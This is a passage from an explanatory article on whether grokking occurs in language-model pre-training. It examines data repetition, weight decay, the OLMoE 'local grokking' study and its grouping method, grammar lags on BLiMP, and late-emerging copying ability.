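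Larger datasets tolerate more repetition. *To Repeat or Not To Repeat* (2023) found overfitting when a model trained on about 134 million tokens repeated 256 times, but no deterioration with about 537 million tokens repeated as often. *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* (2025) likewise found that larger datasets could be repeated for more epochs before this became much less effective than training on fresh text.

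Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, put these effects into a formula. The simplest version adds this penalty to the loss that a model would have if all its text were new:

penalty = P × R × N/U

R is the number of epochs after the first, N is the number of weights, and U is the number of unique tokens. P is a constant that depends on the training recipe. A 300-million-weight model that trains on 200 million unique tokens for 16 epochs has a penalty of 22.5P. A model that trains on 20 unique tokens per weight for two epochs has a penalty of 0.05P, which is 450 times smaller. Modest repetition of a large corpus should therefore open only a small gap between training and held-out loss, and closing that gap later would improve the model little.

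### Can strong weight decay bring back generalisation?

In many arithmetic experiments, weight decay turns memorisation into generalisation, so pre-training comes closest to those conditions when it combines heavily repeated text with strong weight decay. Lovelace and colleagues trained models of up to one billion weights for as many as 16 epochs, with weight decay between 0.1 and 3. Raising weight decay from 0.1 to 1 cut P by about 70%. But it also raised the loss after a single epoch, so developers with plenty of text have a reason to keep weight decay low.

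Other studies also found that the usual weight decay is too weak for repeated text. *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025) compared weight decay of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 in ordinary next-token models. Results improved with each increase, and 0.1 failed to prevent overfitting. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) found that weight decay also narrowed the gap between training and held-out loss in OLMo-2 models with one billion weights.

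Kim and colleagues went furthest in tuning the training settings, searching for a combination in which changing any one setting would give a worse model. For their largest models, the best weight decay was about 30 times the usual value, and with good settings larger models kept getting better. Even so, the best number of epochs was only 8 or 16. Strong weight decay made repetition more useful by limiting overfitting, which differs from grokking, where a model overfits first and generalizes later.

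None of these studies from 2025 and 2026 reports held-out loss recovering after a model has overfitted a fully repeated corpus. The clearest recovery is in an older paper, *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, which trained models on 100 million tokens for various numbers of epochs. At 200 epochs, loss had risen for every model size, but it was lower again in models trained for longer. Each result came from a separate model, so no single run shows loss falling, rising and falling again. In related runs on the same amount of text, a model with 146 million weights did best at 59 epochs, which gives no sign that the later recovery brought loss below its earlier low.

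Held-out loss also rose in the 2022 division network before it generalised, so a rise alone is not evidence against grokking. Thirty-two or even 100 epochs may be too few, given that small networks needed thousands. Lovelace and colleagues acknowledge that their formula doesn't cover double descent and may not hold for much heavier repetition.

Theory doesn't settle the question either. Yang and colleagues derive a late rise in loss that grows with the square root of training time under certain conditions, but their mathematical model has fixed features. On the lazy-to-rich account, grokking happens when a network starts to learn new features, so the model leaves out the step that might produce a recovery. In their experiments, averaging the outputs of several separately trained models reduces the late rise, which means that part of the overfitting differs from one model to the next.

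Average loss may also be the wrong measure to track. *Entropy-Guided Token Dropout* (2025) repeated specialised text in further pre-training and found that the late rise in loss came from tokens that were hard to predict, while loss on easy tokens stayed near zero. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) fine-tuned models repeatedly on long worked solutions and found that held-out loss rose substantially while accuracy on reasoning tests kept improving. A model could therefore become overconfident about unpredictable words and still get better at applying a rule.

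A direct test would be feasible. Researchers could train a model with 146 million weights on 100 million tokens for 2,000 epochs, which would take about 1.8 × 10²⁰ operations by the usual estimate of six arithmetic operations per weight per token. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* used about five times as much compute for each of its models with 2.8 billion weights. Researchers would need to try strong weight decay and measure accuracy on separate skills, since the average loss could keep rising even if the model grokked some of them.

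## Did a 7-billion-parameter model grok during pre-training?

Li, Fan and Zhou (2026), in *Grokking in Pretraining?*, report that OLMoE, a 7-billion-parameter language model, grokked during pre-training. They studied checkpoints from a run that went through the training text roughly once. Some groups of test questions became easy for the model long after its loss on similar training text had levelled off. Li and colleagues call this local grokking because each group changed at a different time. If they are right, a model can grok with hardly any repetition of its data. But their way of forming the groups would produce sudden, late jumps even in a model that never grokked.

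### A model made of experts

In an ordinary, or dense, transformer, every token passes through all the weights of every layer. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model. Each of its layers contains many small networks, called experts, and a router that scores them for each token and sends the token only to those with the highest scores. Contextual AI, one of OLMoE's developers, reports 64 experts, with 8 active at a time. The model therefore uses only about 1 billion of its weights for each token, according to *OLMoE* (2025). It trained on 5.1 trillion tokens.

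The routers make it easy to record which experts contributed most to processing a text in each of the model's 16 layers. Li and colleagues call this list of experts the text's pathway. Dense models have no equivalent because all their neurons take part at once. Li and colleagues also chose OLMoE because they knew of no other large mixture-of-experts model with public checkpoints from the whole of pre-training.

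### The search for a delay

They took ten evenly spaced checkpoints, from step 5,000 to step 1,100,000, and compared training text with test questions in four domains.

| Domain | Training text | Test questions |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Web pages about mathematics | Problems from DART-Math |
| Code | Source code | Programming problems from HumanEval+ |
| Commonsense | Books | CommonsenseQA |
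| Domain-specific | Wiki pages that mention organic chemistry | College chemistry questions from MMLU |

The paper reports 10,000 training samples and 10,000 test samples for each domain. But HumanEval+ contains only 164 problems, and the college chemistry part of MMLU contains about 100, so the 10,000 test samples in each of those two domains can't all be distinct questions.

For each training text, Li and colleagues measured the average loss per token at every checkpoint. They count a text as memorised from the first checkpoint t at which both of these conditions hold, provided that they also hold at every later checkpoint:

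loss at t ≤ ε

|loss at t − final loss| ≤ δ

They set δ to 0.05 and chose ε separately for each domain so that 20–25% of the texts would count as memorised before the last checkpoint.

OLMoE's raw checkpoints are poor at following instructions, so Li and colleagues fine-tuned each one briefly before testing it. They used LoRA, which trains a small number of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. To reduce the risk that the model had already seen the answers, they also removed the 10% of test questions that a detection method rated most likely to have been in the training data.

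### What they found

Li and colleagues found no domain in which OLMoE fitted most of its training text and only later improved on most test questions, as happens when models grok arithmetic. Instead, it fitted different texts at different times, and benchmark scores started to rise steadily only after it had fitted a certain number of them. That number was much larger for mathematics and code than for the other two domains. *Where to find Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (2025), the earlier version of the paper, describes a less orderly pattern, in which accuracy sometimes rose early and later fell, well before the model had fitted much of the text.

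They therefore grouped the training texts in each domain by the checkpoint from which each text counts as memorised, and the test questions by the checkpoint from which the model consistently answers each one correctly. To pair the groups, they used a small language model to turn every text and question into a vector, calculated the average similarity between each training group and each test group, and chose the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity.

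They show four pairs, all from mathematics:

| Training text fitted from step | Test questions correct from step | Delay in steps |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 125,000 | 120,000 |
| 125,000 | 490,000 | 365,000 |
| 245,000 | 615,000 | 370,000 |
| 370,000 | 855,000 | 485,000 |

In each pair, the loss on the training text was flat before accuracy on the test questions rose sharply. The delays were longer for text the model fitted later. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that harder material needs more time both to memorise and to generalise from.

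These results seem to meet the three tests for grokking: the model fits its training data, fails on unseen examples, and succeeds on them much later. But whether they meet each test depends on how Li and colleagues defined the groups.

### Had the model memorised the text?

A low loss on a text may not result from training on it. At step 5,000, OLMoE had completed less than 0.5% of the steps before the last checkpoint. If the 10,000 mathematics texts were spread evenly through the training data, it had trained on only about 45 of them. Most texts in the first group were therefore new to the model when they counted as memorised, unless that group is very small. Even at step 370,000, the model would have trained on only about a third of the texts.

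Li and colleagues acknowledge that this can happen but still call it memorisation. The first test fails for any such text by the usual definition, because the model can't have stored examples it never trained on.

The threshold for low loss is also generous. Bertolotti and Cazzola (2026), in *A Survey on Grokking*, describe grokking as a delay during which the training loss is close to zero. When Li and colleagues checked how much their choice of ε mattered, using the chemistry texts, they tried values from 1.5 to 2.0. A loss L corresponds to a typical probability of e^(−L) for the correct token, so

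e^(−1.5) ≈ 22% and e^(−2.0) ≈ 14%

A model that has memorised a passage should give the next token a probability near 100%. The thresholds are close to the loss of 1.87 that *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* estimated for an ideal model on web text, although losses on different kinds of text are not strictly comparable. A text could easily pass because it is fairly predictable, even if the model has not memorised it.

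Since ε depends on a quota, about a fifth to a quarter of the texts would count as memorised however well or badly the model had stored them. The other condition, a loss within 0.05 of its final value, shows when the model stopped improving on a text, but that isn't evidence of memorisation either.

A more direct check would be to find out when OLMoE trained on each text, then test whether its loss on that text fell more than its loss on similar text it had not yet trained on. According to Contextual AI, OLMoE's developers released the training data, code and logs, which researchers could use to do this. Li and colleagues do not report such a comparison.

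### How the groups create a jump

The sudden rise in test accuracy has a simpler explanation than grokking. Li and colleagues grouped the questions by the checkpoint at which the model's answers became reliably correct, then plotted each group's accuracy. If a group contains only questions that the model began to answer reliably at step 490,000, its accuracy must rise at that step.

According to the paper's appendix, a question belongs to the earliest checkpoint from which the model's answers are correct at least 80% of the time, with no more than one later mistake. The model must have got the question wrong at the checkpoint just before, or the question would belong to that earlier checkpoint. Accuracy in every group therefore has to be zero immediately before the group's starting point and high from then on.

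Even a model that had learned nothing would produce this pattern. Suppose it answers 10,000 yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin at each of ten checkpoints, and a researcher groups the questions by the checkpoint from which all the answers are right. One question in 16, or about 625, will be wrong at the seventh checkpoint and right at the eighth, ninth and tenth. The accuracy of that group would be:

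| Checkpoint | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 to 6 | About 50% |
| 7 | 0% |
| 8 to 10 | 100% |

The 2025 version of the paper describes accuracy that stays near chance for a long time and then rises abruptly to perfect generalisation. Accuracy on these 625 questions would follow the same pattern.

OLMoE was not guessing throughout, and its benchmark scores improved. The example shows only that the shape of the curves for each group can't distinguish grokking from gradual learning or luck. Even if a model's average accuracy rose slowly and smoothly throughout training, sorting its questions this way would split that rise into a series of jumps.

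The remaining evidence for a delay is that the jump comes after the model has fitted the matching training text. Each of the four reported delays is the difference between the two steps that define the groups (for example, 490,000 − 125,000 = 365,000 steps), so the delays are meaningful only if the groups are paired in a meaningful way.

### Would random pairs show the same delay?

Li and colleagues report no control in which they paired the groups at random, but the steps they give allow a rough calculation. Assume that there is one test group for each of the nine checkpoints from step 5,000 to step 980,000. The average of those nine steps is about 491,000. The four training groups have an average of about 186,000, so random pairing would give an expected delay of

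491,000 − 186,000 = 305,000 steps

The four reported delays average 335,000 steps. Most of that average, perhaps all, could come from choosing training groups that the model fitted early. Li and colleagues concentrated on these groups because more checkpoints follow them. That is reasonable for studying what happens after the model fits a group, but it leaves more room for long delays than for negative ones.

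Pairing all the groups would remove this bias. If nine training groups and nine test groups had the same nine starting steps, every one-to-one pairing would have an average delay of zero. The four positive delays add up to 1,340,000 steps, so the other five pairs would have to average about −268,000 steps. In some of those pairs, the model would answer the questions correctly before it had fitted the matching text.

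The order of the four pairs is harder to explain by chance. If the pairing were random, the text the model fitted earliest would tend to have the longest delay, because most test groups come long after it. The reported delays follow the opposite order. The earliest training group was paired with the earliest of the four test groups, the next with the next, and so on, which is only one of the 24 possible ways to pair these eight groups.

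This suggests that the similarity measure reflects something real, perhaps difficulty. Web pages about simple arithmetic might resemble simple problems, and a model would learn both early. That would explain the order even if the text had no delayed effect on the answers. Four pairs from one domain are also too few to establish a general link between difficulty and delay.

Even if the pairs were reliable, the unseen questions would test a different task from the one the model trained on, so a later rise in the test score might not be grokking. Reading books and answering commonsense questions are especially different tasks.

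OLMoE also kept getting new text during the delays. It trained on 5.1 trillion tokens over at least 1.1 million steps, or at most about 4.6 million tokens per step, so the shortest delay covers roughly half a trillion tokens and the longest about 2 trillion. In the arithmetic experiments, late success can't come from new examples because the training set stays the same, but OLMoE's could come from any of the text it trained on during the delay. The third test is therefore hard to apply even where the improvement is real.

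### Pathways that grow more alike

Most of the paper is about what happens inside OLMoE after its loss on a text levels off, and this part does not depend on how Li and colleagues grouped the test questions. They expected the model to process related texts more and more similarly as it moved from memorising them to generalising, and they looked for this change in the pathways.

To find a text's pathway, they average the routers' weights over all its tokens and rank the experts in each layer by average weight. Starting from the top, they select experts until the selection accounts for 70% of the layer's total weight. The pathway is the list of selected experts' numbers, layer by layer. The distance between two pathways is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one list into the other.

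Early in pre-training, nearly all texts took similar routes. The routes then diverged, but after the model had fitted a group of texts, the routes within that group started to become more similar again. Routes changed most in the early layers, while those in the last layer kept diverging. Li and colleagues interpret the overall convergence as the model learning computations that related texts can share.

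The change was fairly small. The average distance across all four domains stayed between roughly 525 and 555, a range of about 5% of its value. Some individual domains varied more.

The other measure follows one text from layer to layer. Each router holds a vector for every expert, and Li and colleagues average these vectors according to how much the text uses each expert. This gives one vector e_l for each layer l. Pathway consistency compares the vectors of neighbouring layers:

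C = 1 − average of cos(e_l, e_(l+1)) / largest cos(e_l, e_(l+1))

A cosine near 1 means the two vectors point in nearly the same direction, so a high C means the route changes a lot between layers. However, the paper treats a rising value as greater consistency in its results, so the reported values may have the opposite sign from the formula.

### Can pathways predict benchmark scores?

Li and colleagues suggest that developers could use the two measures to monitor a model during pre-training, without tuning or testing it. They correlated the measures with benchmark accuracy across checkpoints. A correlation of 1 or −1 means a perfect straight-line relationship, and 0 means no straight-line relationship.

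| Domain | Pathway distance | Pathway consistency | Training loss | Loss on other text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | −0.95 | 0.92 | −0.04 | 0.48 |
| Code | −0.93 | 0.98 | −0.07 | 0.55 |
| Commonsense | −0.98 | 0.98 | 0.64 | −0.58 |
| Domain-specific | −0.93 | 0.99 | 0.79 | −0.33 |

The pathway measures clearly tracked accuracy better than loss did, but the correlations come from very few checkpoints. Li and colleagues left out the checkpoints before accuracy began its steady rise. The 2025 version mentions a straight-line fit to five checkpoints, and the rank correlations in both versions are consistent with four to six. With so few points, all from a period chosen because accuracy was rising, almost any quantity that moves steadily in one direction will correlate strongly with accuracy. The number of training steps probably would too, but Li and colleagues don't compare their measures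 with it.

The researchers ruled out some other explanations for the falling distances. Training includes a rule that spreads tokens more evenly among the experts, which might have changed all routes in the same way. But distances between mathematics texts and code fluctuated without a clear trend, whereas distances within a domain fell. Across 141,530 pairs of texts, how evenly the experts were used explained only about 6% of the variation in distance. The fall also persisted when the researchers changed the 70% cut-off or the thresholds for memorisation.

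These checks support the claim that OLMoE keeps reorganising its routes after its loss on a text has settled. They don't test whether generalisation is delayed, since none of them concerns the pairs of training and test groups.

Routers in other models seem to settle much earlier than Li and colleagues' description of the early pathways as "random" might suggest. *FLAME-MoE* (2025), a study of another set of open mixture-of-experts models, compares the experts chosen for each token during training with those chosen at the end. Agreement rose sharply within the first few thousand steps, and most layers had passed 70% by the midpoint of training. If OLMoE behaves similarly, much of this early change would fall before the checkpoint at step 125,000, and later changes would refine an established pattern. This fits Li and colleagues' measurements, in which OLMoE's routers settled faster than its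 experts.

### What the theorem covers

The paper also offers a mathematical reason why shared pathways should help. It proves an upper limit on a model's average squared error on new examples:

error ≤ (C₁λ²/n) yᵀ(H + λI)⁻²y + C₂σ²(D + ln(1/δ))/n

Here n is the number of training examples, y is the list of their correct answers, λ is the regularisation strength, σ² is the amount of noise in the answers, and C₁ and C₂ are constants. The limit holds with probability 1 − δ, where δ is unrelated to the memorisation threshold. The matrix H measures how similarly the model treats each pair of examples. It treats two examples similarly if the router sends them to the same experts and those experts respond to them in similar ways.

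D is the effective dimension, roughly the number of independent patterns that the model can fit:

D = Tr(H(H + λI)⁻¹)

The first part of the limit is the bias, or error from patterns the model can't express. The second part grows with D and reflects how sensitive the model is to noise. Li and colleagues argue that D falls sharply when pathways become more structured, and that this improves generalisation.

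A small case shows when that works. We use 100 training examples with answers of +1 or −1, set λ, σ² and both constants to 1, and ignore the logarithmic term.

| How the model treats the examples | D | Bias part | Noise part |
|---|---|---|---|
| As unrelated to one another | 50 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| All alike, and all have the same answer | 0.99 | 0.0001 | 0.01 |
| All alike, but half have the opposite answer | 0.99 | 1 | 0.01 |

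Sharing a pathway greatly lowers the limit when the examples need the same answer. When they need different answers, the model wrongly treats them alike, and the bias part cancels the benefit. A lower D alone therefore doesn't guarantee better generalisation.

The theorem applies to a single layer with a fixed router, whereas the paper's explanation of grokking is about routes that change during training. The theorem also assumes lazy training, in which the experts' weights stay close to their starting values. Kumar and colleagues proposed that a network groks when it leaves the lazy regime. The 2025 version includes the caveat that the analysis may not extend to deeper or more varied models.

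Li and colleagues also trained one-layer models with 16 experts on artificial data, giving each a different random router that stayed fixed during training. Routers that produced more varied pathways gave a higher D. This connects their distance measure to the theorem, but because the routers were fixed, the experiment can't show whether changing routes cause late generalisation.

### Does tuning each checkpoint distort the result?

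*A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* makes two objections to the study. Li and colleagues fine-tuned every checkpoint before testing it, so their results may not reflect pre-training alone. They also defined grokking using the training loss, without a validation split.

The objection about tuning is serious for mathematics, the domain with the four pairs, because Li and colleagues tuned each checkpoint for three epochs on mathematics problems with solutions. A later checkpoint may learn more from the same tuning, so a sudden gain could partly reflect how well the model learns from those problems. In the 2025 version, Li and colleagues mention that fine-tuning can introduce confounding factors and give this as a reason to want a measure that doesn't need it.

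Li and colleagues reply that they deliberately kept the tuning light. When they doubled the rank of LoRA, which determines how many weights it adds, the correlations on commonsense questions hardly changed, so the correlations are less likely to depend on that setting. However, both versions of the test used checkpoints tuned on the same data, so the comparison can't show what the model could do before tuning.

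Li and colleagues give a better answer with an experiment that used no fine-tuning. They trained nanoMoE, a mixture-of-experts model with 55 million weights, on about 25 billion tokens of web text and tested ten checkpoints directly on four commonsense benchmarks. Once the loss on a group of texts had levelled off, the texts' pathways again became more alike, and the two pathway measures had absolute correlations of about 0.8 to 1.0 with benchmark accuracy. The link between pathways and benchmark scores therefore doesn't require fine-tuning, though the small number of checkpoints remains a problem. The experiment does not replicate local grokking, because they did not report delays between paired training and test groups in nanoMoE.

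They also cite studies of other mixture-of-experts models, in which encouraging related inputs to take similar pathways improved performance. This is some of the better evidence that pathways matter, because researchers changed the pathways instead of only observing them. But they made those changes after pre-training, so the studies provide little evidence about when a model generalises during it.

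Nobody appears to have repeated the analysis of paired groups on a dense model, though Li and colleagues hope to construct "virtual pathways" for such models in future work. *Train Smarter, Not Longer* (2026) reports a loosely similar result in experiments on reusing training data, where performance peaked, declined and then rose again. It cites Li and colleagues and calls this reminiscent of grokking, but leaves open whether the later rise comes from a model learning general patterns after memorising its data.

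## Do grammar, copying and facts generalise late in pre-training?

The OLMoE study compared training text with benchmark questions of a different kind, so it was hard to tell what the model had fitted from what it had generalised. Narrower abilities are easier to follow. Researchers have tracked grammar, copying and factual recall through pre-training, mostly in small models, and found that each can appear late or suddenly with little visible change in the overall loss. Whether any of these changes is grokking depends on what the model had already fitted when the ability appeared.

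### Grammar with and without exposure

For *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues trained models with 35, 60 and 130 million weights from scratch on C4, a large collection of web text. Each run lasted 2,000 steps and covered about 200 million tokens, with a checkpoint every 100 steps. The main results come from three runs of the 60-million-weight model with different random seeds.

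They tested the checkpoints on BLiMP, a benchmark with 67 sets of sentence pairs, each set covering one point of English grammar. One pair is "Paula references Robert" and "Paula reference Robert". The model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50%.

The researchers extracted a critical phrase from each sentence in a pair, the shortest stretch that contains the difference and the context needed to judge it. Here the phrases are "Paula references" and "Paula reference". A pair counts as exposed if either phrase, even the ungrammatical one, occurs word for word in the 2,000 steps of training text. The lag is the number of steps between the first checkpoint with 80% accuracy on exposed pairs and the first with 80% on unexposed pairs.

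Two groups of sentences might reach 80% at different times by chance, so Muckatira and colleagues also split each set at random 1,000 times, keeping the two groups the same size, and counted how often a random split gave a lag at least as long as the real one.

| Point of grammar | Exposed / unexposed pairs | Lag in each run (steps) | Runs with p < 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Determiner and noun, set 1 ("this sketch") | 873 / 127 | 500, 200, 100 | 2 of 3 |
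| Determiner and noun, set 2 | 883 / 117 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 of 3 |
| Subject and verb, set 1 ("Paula references") | 383 / 617 | 500, 300, 400 | 3 of 3 |
| Subject and verb, set 2 ("students perform") | 476 / 524 | 300, 900, not measurable | 2 of 2 |
| Irregular past forms ("the mushroom went") | 234 / 766 | 500, 600, 500 | 3 of 3 |
| Sentences with "there" ("There is soon to be") | 254 / 681 | 500, 400, 400 | 3 of 3 |

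In the run without a measurable lag, accuracy on the unexposed pairs never reached 80%. Thirteen of the 17 tests were significant, compared with about one expected by chance, so the lag in these sets is real, whatever its cause.

The 35- and 130-million-weight models also generally learned exposed pairs before unexposed ones. In most sets, the smallest model reached 80% on unexposed pairs earlier than the largest one. Muckatira and colleagues suggest that a small model has less spare capacity and so has to find general patterns sooner. But they also trained the largest model with half the learning rate, which alone could have slowed its learning.

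### How 67 sets became five

Only a few of BLiMP's sets made it into the main analysis.

| Outcome | Number of sets |
|---|---|
| Excluded: accuracy already averaged at least 70% over steps 100 to 300 | 19 |
| Excluded: accuracy never reached 80% | 27 |
| Excluded: no phrase shorter than the sentence captures the contrast | 6 |
| Excluded: fewer than 100 exposed pairs, or unexposed pairs never reached 80% | 9 |
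| Excluded: no significant lag | 1 |
| Kept | 5 |

Muckatira and colleagues correctly point out that nothing in the first four rows requires exposed pairs to improve first, and they openly report the set without a lag, so "five out of six" is a fair summary of the sets they could test. It is not an estimate for grammar as a whole, because the 19 sets that the model learned almost at once might have had lags too short to detect with checkpoints 100 steps apart.

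Not all the filters favour the claim, though. They also removed sets in which the model got many exposed pairs right but never reached 80% on the unexposed ones. In one set of irregular nouns, for example, accuracy on unexposed pairs peaked at 53.6%. With longer training, the model might have generalised after a very long lag, or not at all.

### Exposure or common words?

A phrase is more likely to occur in a text if its words are common. Suppose "this" makes up one token in 250 and combines with nouns at random. In 200 million tokens, the expected number of times it comes before a particular noun is

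200,000,000 × (1/250) × (the noun's share of all tokens)

This gives 80 for a noun that makes up one token in 10,000, so the phrase is almost certain to occur, but only 0.08 for a noun that makes up one token in 10 million, so the phrase has about an 8% chance of occurring. Sorting pairs by exposure is therefore nearly the same as sorting them by how common their words are. The model also gets 20,000 chances to learn how the common noun behaves and only 20 for the rare one, so it would probably learn the common noun's grammar first even if the phrase had never come up.

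There is independent evidence that frequency matters this early. Chang and colleagues (2024) followed one million held-out tokens through five pre-training runs and found that models learn frequent tokens earlier, as Barez, Wu and colleagues describe in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*.

The random divisions can't rule this out, because they spread common and rare words evenly across both groups. Neither the paper nor its appendix controls for word frequency. Muckatira and colleagues do cite Ruzzetti, Zanzotto and Caselli (2026), who found that common words give fully trained models only a small advantage on grammar. But that is weak evidence about the first 2,000 steps, when a model has hardly seen the rarer words.

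The timing also points towards frequency. In the first subject-verb set, the median run reached 80% on unexposed pairs at step 600, and the lag was at least 300 steps in every run. At least one model must therefore have reached 80% on the exposed pairs by step 300, after 15% of its training text. A phrase that occurs once in the full 2,000 steps has a 15% chance of appearing by then. Some of the "exposed" pairs that the model got right had probably not yet appeared in its training text.

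Two experiments could distinguish between the explanations. Researchers could compare exposed and unexposed pairs whose words are equally common. A better test would be to delete chosen phrases from one model's training text, leave them in another's, and check whether the first model learns those pairs later than the second.

### Did the model memorise the exposed phrases?

Grokking also requires the model to fit its training examples first, and there is little evidence that this happened. The training loss was 6.12 at step 300, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 0.2% for the correct token, and 4.00 at step 2,000, or about 1.8%. The model could still have memorised some short phrases despite these averages, but the study didn't measure this. A model can score 80% on a two-choice test without having memorised the phrase.

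When the model first succeeded on exposed pairs, it sometimes already got most unexposed pairs right. In one run of the set with "there", accuracy on the unexposed pairs reached 70% at step 800 and 80% at step 1,400. The lag for this set was 400 or 500 steps in every run, so the exposed pairs must have reached 80% at step 900 or 1,000, after the unexposed pairs reached 70%. Both accuracies were rising, about ten points apart. The first subject-verb set looks more like grokking. In the same run, its unexposed pairs did not reach 70% until step 600, at least 300 steps after the exposed pairs reached 80%.

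Muckatira and colleagues call the effect an analogue of grokking and contrast it with the much longer gaps in networks trained for many epochs. They also note that the model may have seen the grammatical rule in other sentences, even when an example is "unexposed".

### What changed inside the model

They also looked for internal changes that might accompany the lag. One measure is code length, the number of bits needed to encode a phrase using the model's predictions:

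code length = −Σ log₂ p(token)

A phrase that the model gives a probability of 1 in 1,024 has a code length of 10 bits. For most of the five points of grammar, the code length of the unexposed grammatical phrases fell mainly during the lag and changed little afterwards. Muckatira and colleagues take this as a sign that the model was learning the underlying pattern during the lag.

However, most text probably became easier to predict over the same steps. The training loss fell from 7.59 at step 100 to 4.91 at step 600, three-quarters of its total fall up to step 2,000. The researchers measured code length only for unexposed phrases, so there is no comparison with exposed phrases or with text unrelated to the rule.

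A more specific measure is the margin, the log probability of the grammatical sentence minus that of the ungrammatical one. For the first determiner-noun set, it rose from −1.87 at step 100 to +3.12 at step 2,000, and accuracy rose from 21% to 90%. The model's preference for correct grammar therefore grew, and the change isn't an artefact of counting right and wrong answers. But 21% is far below the 50% expected from guessing, so something other than grammar, perhaps how common each form was, must have led the model to prefer the wrong form in most pairs at first.

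The researchers then examined the model's representations. For each pair, they computed a "concept vector" by subtracting the final-layer vector for the ungrammatical sentence from the one for the grammatical sentence. They averaged these vectors over the exposed pairs and tested whether the average direction separated grammatical from ungrammatical sentences in the unexposed pairs. As training went on, the separation clearly improved for three of the five points of grammar. Irregular past forms were already separable early in training, while separation for the second subject-verb set stayed near chance even though the model's accuracy on that set rose.

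They also used effective rank to measure how many independent directions the concept vectors covered. Effective rank is 1 if all the vectors vary along a single line and 10 if they vary equally in ten directions. It fluctuated during the lag and was higher afterwards than at step 100 for all five points. This increase doesn't look like many separate cases collapsing into one simple rule, as happens when an arithmetic network learns an orderly code. However, vectors in a final layer also reflect which words the model expects next.

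The most concrete result came from the attention heads. In "Raymond is selling this sketch", the noun must be singular to agree with "this". One head in an early layer attended from "sketch" mostly to "Raymond" at step 100, and mostly to "this" after the model had generalised. Across the set, the share of that head's attention going to the right word rose by about 0.8, on a scale from 0 to 1. For the other points of grammar, the largest increases in a single head were between 0.35 and 0.63, in later layers.

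These comparisons start at step 100, when the model had learned almost nothing, so they include whatever it learned about both exposed and unexposed pairs. They can't show that the heads changed during the lag in particular.

### Syntactic attention in BERT

In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues had already found a link between attention and grammar and tested it by intervening in training. They trained BERT models on books and Wikipedia and measured how well attention heads picked out grammatical connections, such as the one between a verb and its object. The heads became good at this within a brief window, and accuracy on BLiMP improved sharply soon afterwards. Both changes happened during the same steep fall in the loss, between about 20,000 and 30,000 steps.

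They then added a term to the loss that penalised attention between grammatically connected words, or rewarded it. After 100,000 steps, the averages over three runs were:

| Attention to connected words | Loss | BLiMP accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 74% |
| Penalised throughout | 2.02 | 67% |
| Rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 74% |
| Penalised for the first 3,000 steps only | 1.75 | 75% |

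When the penalty was applied throughout training, the model's grammar never improved sharply. This is stronger evidence that attention matters than a change that merely coincides with the improvement. The model still scored well above chance, so it must have had other ways to handle some of the grammar. Chen and colleagues also saw the sudden changes when they used continuous measures instead of accuracy.

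The order of events resembles that of a network building a general rule before its accuracy jumps. But BERT's grammar improved suddenly while the model was still learning to predict its training text and the loss was falling steeply, so there was no delay between fitting the text and generalising from it. Chen and colleagues describe a "memorization phase" between the change in attention and the improvement in grammar. They identify this phase by a rise in the complexity of the model's representations, which does not test whether the model had stored particular sentences.

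### Copying random strings

Lv, Xie and colleagues (2024) use the word more strongly in *Language Models "Grok" to Copy*. They trained a model with 162 million weights on 40 billion tokens and tested whether it could copy from earlier in its input. Each test contained 50 sequences of random tokens, about 18 tokens long on average, followed by the first 12 tokens of one of the sequences. The model had to produce the next 6 tokens of that sequence. Because the sequences were random, it couldn't have memorised the answers in training.

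The training loss levelled off after about 5 billion tokens. Copying was still poor at 10 billion and improved sharply at 15 billion. Lv and colleagues interpret the flat loss as a sign that the model had fitted its training data, and the sharp improvement as late generalisation.

This is a looser sense of grokking than the one in arithmetic, because the model had not memorised a set of copying problems and then found the rule behind them. In their reply to reviewers, Lv and colleagues accept that the training loss does not level off completely, as it does in the usual experiments, because the model keeps improving at other things. They propose judging grokking by performance on a later task instead. By that definition, any skill that appears after the average loss starts to fall more slowly could count.

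They do offer one piece of evidence that copying within the training text had settled early. The in-context learning score is the loss on a text's 500th token minus the loss on its 50th, so it measures how much the model gains from having more earlier text. It stabilised at −0.5 after about 1.85 billion tokens, long before the surge. But earlier text helps in many ways besides exact copying, such as by revealing the topic. Copying ordinary repetition is also much easier than finding one random string among 50, so the late success may only show that the harder task takes longer to learn.

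Evidence about the mechanism fits this reading. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) describes pairs of attention heads that work together across layers to find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict the token that followed it. Barez and colleagues report that these induction heads formed in that study's models between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training. Lv and colleagues found that induction heads appeared first in shallow layers and later in deeper ones. The basic mechanism may therefore have been present early but become reliable enough for long random strings only later.

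The scoring could also make the improvement look more abrupt. If a model copies each token correctly with probability p, independently of the others, it gets all six right with probability p⁶. This is under 2% when p is 50%, 26% when p is 80%, and 74% when p is 95%.

Lv and colleagues give two other parallels with grokking. When they halved or doubled the batch size, the model still needed around 38,000 steps to learn to copy, so the number of tokens it processed also halved or doubled. They connect this with earlier work in which the amount of data did not affect the speed of grokking. But the arithmetic networks of Power and colleagues took much longer to generalise with less data, so this does not hold for grokking in general. Lv and colleagues also found that randomly disabling 10% of the attention during training brought the surge forward from 15 billion to 10 billion tokens, and that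 weight decay raised the final accuracy. Both techniques encourage grokking in small networks, but they also help with many kinds of learning that involve no delay.

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) also reports that copying emerges sharply in the models that learn it. It finds that a related skill, continuing a repeated pattern, also emerges sharply, and sooner in larger models. It attributes the sharp change in this related skill to models abruptly learning attention patterns. This explanation does not require the model to memorise anything first.

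### A plateau before facts

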